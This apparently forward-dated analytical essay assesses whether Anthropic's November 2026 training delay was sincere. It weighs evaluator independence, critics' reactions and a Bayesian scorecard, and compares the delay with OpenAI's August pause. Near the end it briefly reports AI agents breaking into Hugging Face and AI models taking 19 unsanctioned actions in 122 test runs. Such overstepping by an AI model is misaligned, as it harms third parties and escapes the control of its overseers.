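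METR's access would be enough to check most of the strong clause above. An evaluator inside the company could watch the hacking test and see when a training job began. Publishing the result may be harder, because Anthropic regards some information about its computing and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's development appeared in November with much of its best evidence redacted. A lab designing a pause could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand that the evaluator may publish the start date and a yes or no on each condition.

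The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, makes weaker promises. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor and send the reports to an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The accord does not specify when a company must stop work or what must be true before it restarts. It also has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

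### How independent the evaluators are

METR's critics object to its origins and connections. It grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Olson writes that sceptics consider METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic a "non-starter" for competitors.

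METR says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, though the companies give it free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it could probably keep operating if it lost a lab's goodwill. Losing access to the lab's models would hurt it more, because it would then have little to report.

Whether METR's ties matter depends on what it is asked to judge. People who worry about AI catastrophe are unlikely to approve a dangerous restart as a favour to the company, and might well ask it to wait longer. They would be less convincing judges of whether the danger justified a pause in the first place, because they already shared the lab's fears. A rival such as Google would also have reason to object to people with ties to Anthropic inspecting its secrets. The fear of leaks has some basis, since METR disclosed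 two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic will pay for its work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they have other significant business with. By that standard METR is the better choice, and a lab that wanted to convince its critics could let them choose a second evaluator.

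### What bank examiners have achieved

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place permanently inside the largest banks, arguing that a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

The evidence on bank supervision is mixed. In 2020 Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American banks that received more of their supervisors' time with similar banks that received less. The more closely supervised banks made safer loans and were no less profitable. But the economists worked for a supervisor, and they measured supervisors' attention in general, not just the work of resident examiners. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it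 collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

Those supervisors could have ordered the bank to act, but METR has no such authority over Anthropic. METR can, however, publish its findings, which bank examiners normally cannot do. But six people can read only a fraction of what a company of 5,300 produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. That is a fair objection to a general audit, though six people should be enough to check a few published conditions for one training run.

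Without a law, a lab would have to give its evaluator the power to enforce those conditions. It could promise not to restart until the evaluator had published a verdict, and to forfeit its deposit if it restarted despite a negative one. The evaluator would then share the blame if a run it had approved went wrong, so it might refuse the role or insist on stricter tests than the lab had offered.

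## Judging Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic has said more about its November delay than about any earlier pause, which makes it a good case for a full judgement. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, together with a hold on general release, the 14-day wait and his five principles for a law. Many people who replied that week argued about the law and hardly mentioned the delay.

### Officials, investors and the press

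European officials mostly took the warning at face value. EU digital ministers met in Brussels the next day, and Hungary's technology minister told Politico that governments had to act when the head of even one leading lab publishes such an essay, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. France's minister wanted Europe to help shape the safety rules, UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports. Germany's minister was less enthusiastic, saying that Europe was still catching up and that slowing down at its expense was not the best idea, according to Semblen's digest of the coverage, *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. None of them had to decide whether Anthropic was sincere, because a treaty could be a good idea either way. They were also reacting to Anthropic's encryption results, which came out at about the same time.

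Senator Sanders believed Anthropic's warning but did not trust the company to act on it. In a speech in Washington on 2 December, he called AI a national emergency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he quoted Amodei's statement that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, then questioned whether technology companies and their wealthy leaders could be trusted to regulate themselves.

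Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although index funds had to buy them anyway.

Most news reports repeated Amodei's account of the delay, including his statement that no incident had caused it. But the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, pointed out the gap between Anthropic's own wait and the one he wants the law to require. Semblen found that eight outlets reported the share-price rise and only four reported the proposed government power to block models. The count is rough because it omits the Associated Press story on the essay, which quotes the proposal. Still, some readers probably learned that the shares had risen but not that the company wanted regulators to be able to stop its training runs.

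### Critics who called it self-serving

The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker. He objected to the regulator's power and to rules that only large labs could afford to follow. He did not dispute that Anthropic had postponed a training run.

The best-known complaints on behalf of open-weight developers date from September. After Amodei's first essay, Mark Zuckerberg told the labs to police themselves without a cartel, and the investment commentator Ed Dowd said the labs wanted standards that open-source rivals would have to meet. A delay at Anthropic alone gives those rivals time to catch up, so they have little reason to object to it. David Sacks also focused on the legislation. According to Semblen, he said on 30 November that Anthropic's draft bill set a lower threshold for frontier models than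 Amodei's essay implied.

Two critics attacked the delay itself. An X user called it a missed schedule presented as restraint. Tech Trenches made its best point by noting that Anthropic described the same delay to investors as a risk in October and to everyone else as leadership in November. It also pointed out that the four-month hold on Mythos got a defensive post on X months afterwards, whereas the six-week delay got news coverage and a legislative programme. That suggests Anthropic wanted attention in November, but a company that paused mainly for applause would have publicised the longer pause more, and sooner. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something, because lying in a prospectus is risky.

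Heather A. Cam, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, was slightly more worried that the delay was fake because it would end at about the time the new Congress takes its seats. The dates do match, but a lab that wanted to impress the new Congress would do better to still be waiting when the hearings began.

### Critics who called it too small

Safety researchers made the opposite complaint. Lifland commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts and called the essay a step in the right direction, but he would prefer a much broader pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI's dangers, said the proposed waiting periods were "too fast", according to Semblen.

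The harshest critic was Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that the offer of 14 days "very nearly makes me speechless". He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer control its models, and that nothing else advances during each wait. Anthropic would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, and he thinks both assumptions favour the company. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

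These critics mostly did not accuse Anthropic of lying, though Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said Anthropic's lobbying had undermined regulation. Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but says the company sometimes, though not always, does the right thing when that hurts its own interests.

Their complaint still bears on sincerity, because a lab that really feared a catastrophe might be expected to do much more than this. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), a position Scott Alexander opposed in an essay this autumn.

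Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explained why a frightened lab might keep going. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely, unless it persuades the rivals to stop as well. If a stop by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, stopping alone is worthwhile only when

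95*p* + 60 × (1 − *p*) > 80

where *p* is the chance that the others follow. That requires *p* to be above 57%. A sincere lab with these beliefs would choose a short delay, and one with Häggström's beliefs would stop. The trouble is that a company which wants to keep going would also like to believe that it is the safest one to do so. The small size of the delay is therefore mild evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, and much weaker than it would be if stopping alone were obviously the right thing to do.

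### What the public thinks

There is much less evidence about the wider public. In his speech, Sanders said 81% of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI and 70% oppose AI data centres in their communities. Hindustan Times gives neither the pollster nor the wording of the questions. Neither figure measures trust in the labs. Someone might want more regulation because they believe Amodei's warnings or because they think he is a fraud.

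A poll could ask about the delay: "Anthropic says it postponed training its next AI model to improve safety. What do you think was the main reason?" The choices could be safety, publicity, rules that hurt competitors, technical trouble and "don't know". If the pollster told half the respondents that Anthropic had also asked Congress for new rules, the difference between the halves would show how much that request hurt the company's credibility.

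### Scoring the delay

The scorecard below rates each feature of the delay 0, 1 or 2 by how hard it would be for a cynical lab to fake. A 2 means very hard, and a 0 means the lab could fake the feature while giving up almost nothing.

| Feature | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but in the earlier illustration a cynical lab could profit from any pause shorter than nine or ten weeks |
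| Scope | 1 | Pretraining, new general releases and full internal use of one model stopped; smaller research and sales of existing models went on |
| Cost | 1 | Perhaps $0.4 billion of profit if the next model is six weeks late, plus the work of transferred staff, which Anthropic can easily afford |
| Visibility | 0 | Customers lost nothing they already had, and nobody outside saw the planned start date |
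| Restart conditions | 0 | Anthropic has published no test and decides for itself when it is satisfied |
| Outside checks | 1 | METR has staff inside and the law punishes a false prospectus, but no outsider has confirmed the dates |
| Rules requested | 1 | The law would bind Anthropic and spare smaller firms, but Anthropic has not adopted the 60-day wait it wants for everyone |

The total is 5 out of 14, though some of these scores are debatable. For example, the prospectus could earn a point for visibility, and someone who thinks Anthropic was waiting for SpaceX's chips would give no points for cost.

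The restart conditions are a little better than the score suggests. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did too. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the November delay dropped that condition. But Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on the risk assessment before each more powerful training run, Freedom Bunker reports.

### From a score to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says how far the delay should change an observer's mind. In its simplest form,

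odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere lab would do what Anthropic did, divided by the probability that a cynical lab would. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% chance that Anthropic is sincere, or odds of 3 to 7. If the ratio is 2, the odds become 6 to 7, and the chance rises to 6 ÷ 13, or 46%. If the ratio is 10, the odds become 30 to 7, and the chance rises to 30 ÷ 37, or 81%.

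To turn the score into a ratio, assume that a pause with no points is equally likely from either kind of lab and that one with all 14 points is ten times as likely from a sincere lab. If every point multiplies the ratio by the same amount, then

likelihood ratio = 10^(points ÷ 14)

Five points give a ratio of about 2.3, which raises a 30% belief to about 49%, much closer to the 46% case than to the 81% one. An observer who gave the delay 3 points would end at 41%, and one who gave it 7 would end at 58%.

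The formula is crude because it gives every feature equal weight, and length and cost partly measure the same thing. So it helps to estimate the ratio directly too. Suppose 60% of sincere labs in Anthropic's position would have postponed the run, while the rest would have started on time and improved their security along the way. Suppose only 25% of cynical labs would have postponed it, since an essay alone brings publicity and rivals would share the benefit of any law. The ratio is then 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4, almost the same as the score gives.

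The ratio would reach ten only if at most 6% of cynical labs were willing to do what Anthropic did. That seems too low for a six-week delay that cost little, couldn't be observed from outside, and could be ended by the company at any time.

Observers with other starting beliefs would reach other conclusions:

| Starting belief that the lab is sincere | If the act is twice as likely from a sincere lab | After this delay (ratio 2.3) | If it is ten times as likely |
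|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 49% | 81% |
| 60% | 75% | 77% | 94% |

The sceptic who started at 10% should now think Anthropic twice as likely to be sincere, but still probably cynical. The admirer who started at 60% should now be fairly confident in the company's sincerity. They still disagree, even though both followed the same rule. That helps to explain why Parekh, a sympathetic reader of Amodei's essays, wrote that this one "comes with more than words", while Tech Trenches saw a repeat of 2019.

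An observer's starting belief should come from what they knew before November. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. That history raises the starting belief, as do the four-month hold on Mythos and Anthropic's decision to turn away firms controlled by China. Amodei cited both decisions in October to defend the company's record, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its old pledge to pause lowers the starting belief. An observer who has counted these facts in the starting belief should not count them again when judging the delay.

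The same delay could also become weaker evidence as AI improves. Afterimage, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, doubted that Amodei would fake a pause now, because he would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for a very minor gain. Afterimage would worry more if superintelligence were only a few months away. A few weeks of secret progress might then be worth more to a lab than its reputation, so more of the cynical labs would be willing to fake a pause and the ratio would fall.

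### Compared with OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's pause in August scores lower, at about 3 points. It earns no points for length, because RL on the latest models stopped for only two weeks, and none for visibility, restart conditions or outside checks. It earns one point for scope, one for cost because OpenAI stopped training already under way, and one because the announcement did not depend on new rules. Three points give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises a 30% belief to 41%.

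OpenAI's score may even be too high, because the scorecard leaves out what led to the pause. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and bad press would also have had good reason to pause. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its November delay, which makes damage control a less likely motive. Its stated aim of improving alignment is more believable because it had alignment problems to fix. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models in 122 test runs in late July, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, according to Freedom Bunker.

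OpenAI's pause did have one advantage as evidence, because a lab cannot easily pass off an interrupted run as an ordinary gap between runs.

### What to watch in January 2027

By the end of January, Anthropic should have either started the run or said that it is extending the delay. The most useful announcement would give the start date and say what had improved since November. If Anthropic started the run just after SpaceX's last chips arrived and announced neither, the chip shortage would become a more plausible explanation for the delay.

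If Anthropic extended the delay into late February, it would earn the second point for length, and the 30% observer's belief would rise from 49% to about 53%. If Anthropic also published a test for restarting, and METR confirmed before the run began that the company had passed it, the score would rise to 9 and the belief to about 65%.

The hold on general release is easier to follow because customers will see the next new frontier model when it comes out. Anthropic tied the hold to better misuse classifiers, so by then it should publish evidence that they have improved. But it may describe the next model as an update to an existing line, as it could have done with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker.

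Anthropic has also said it may lengthen the 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times. A longer wait would be a bigger concession than another short delay to one run, especially if METR checked that staff kept to it.

Outsiders will also be able to check how Anthropic responds to Sanders's bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January. The bill would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. Anthropic is unlikely to support it, but its opposition would be weak evidence of its motives, since Amodei has openly rejected a general halt.

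Anthropic's bill will be more revealing. After the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the clause that overrides state laws, according to Tech Trenches. If the version that reaches Congress still prevents states from requiring stricter evaluations, the company will be asking for weaker regulation than its chief executive described to the public.
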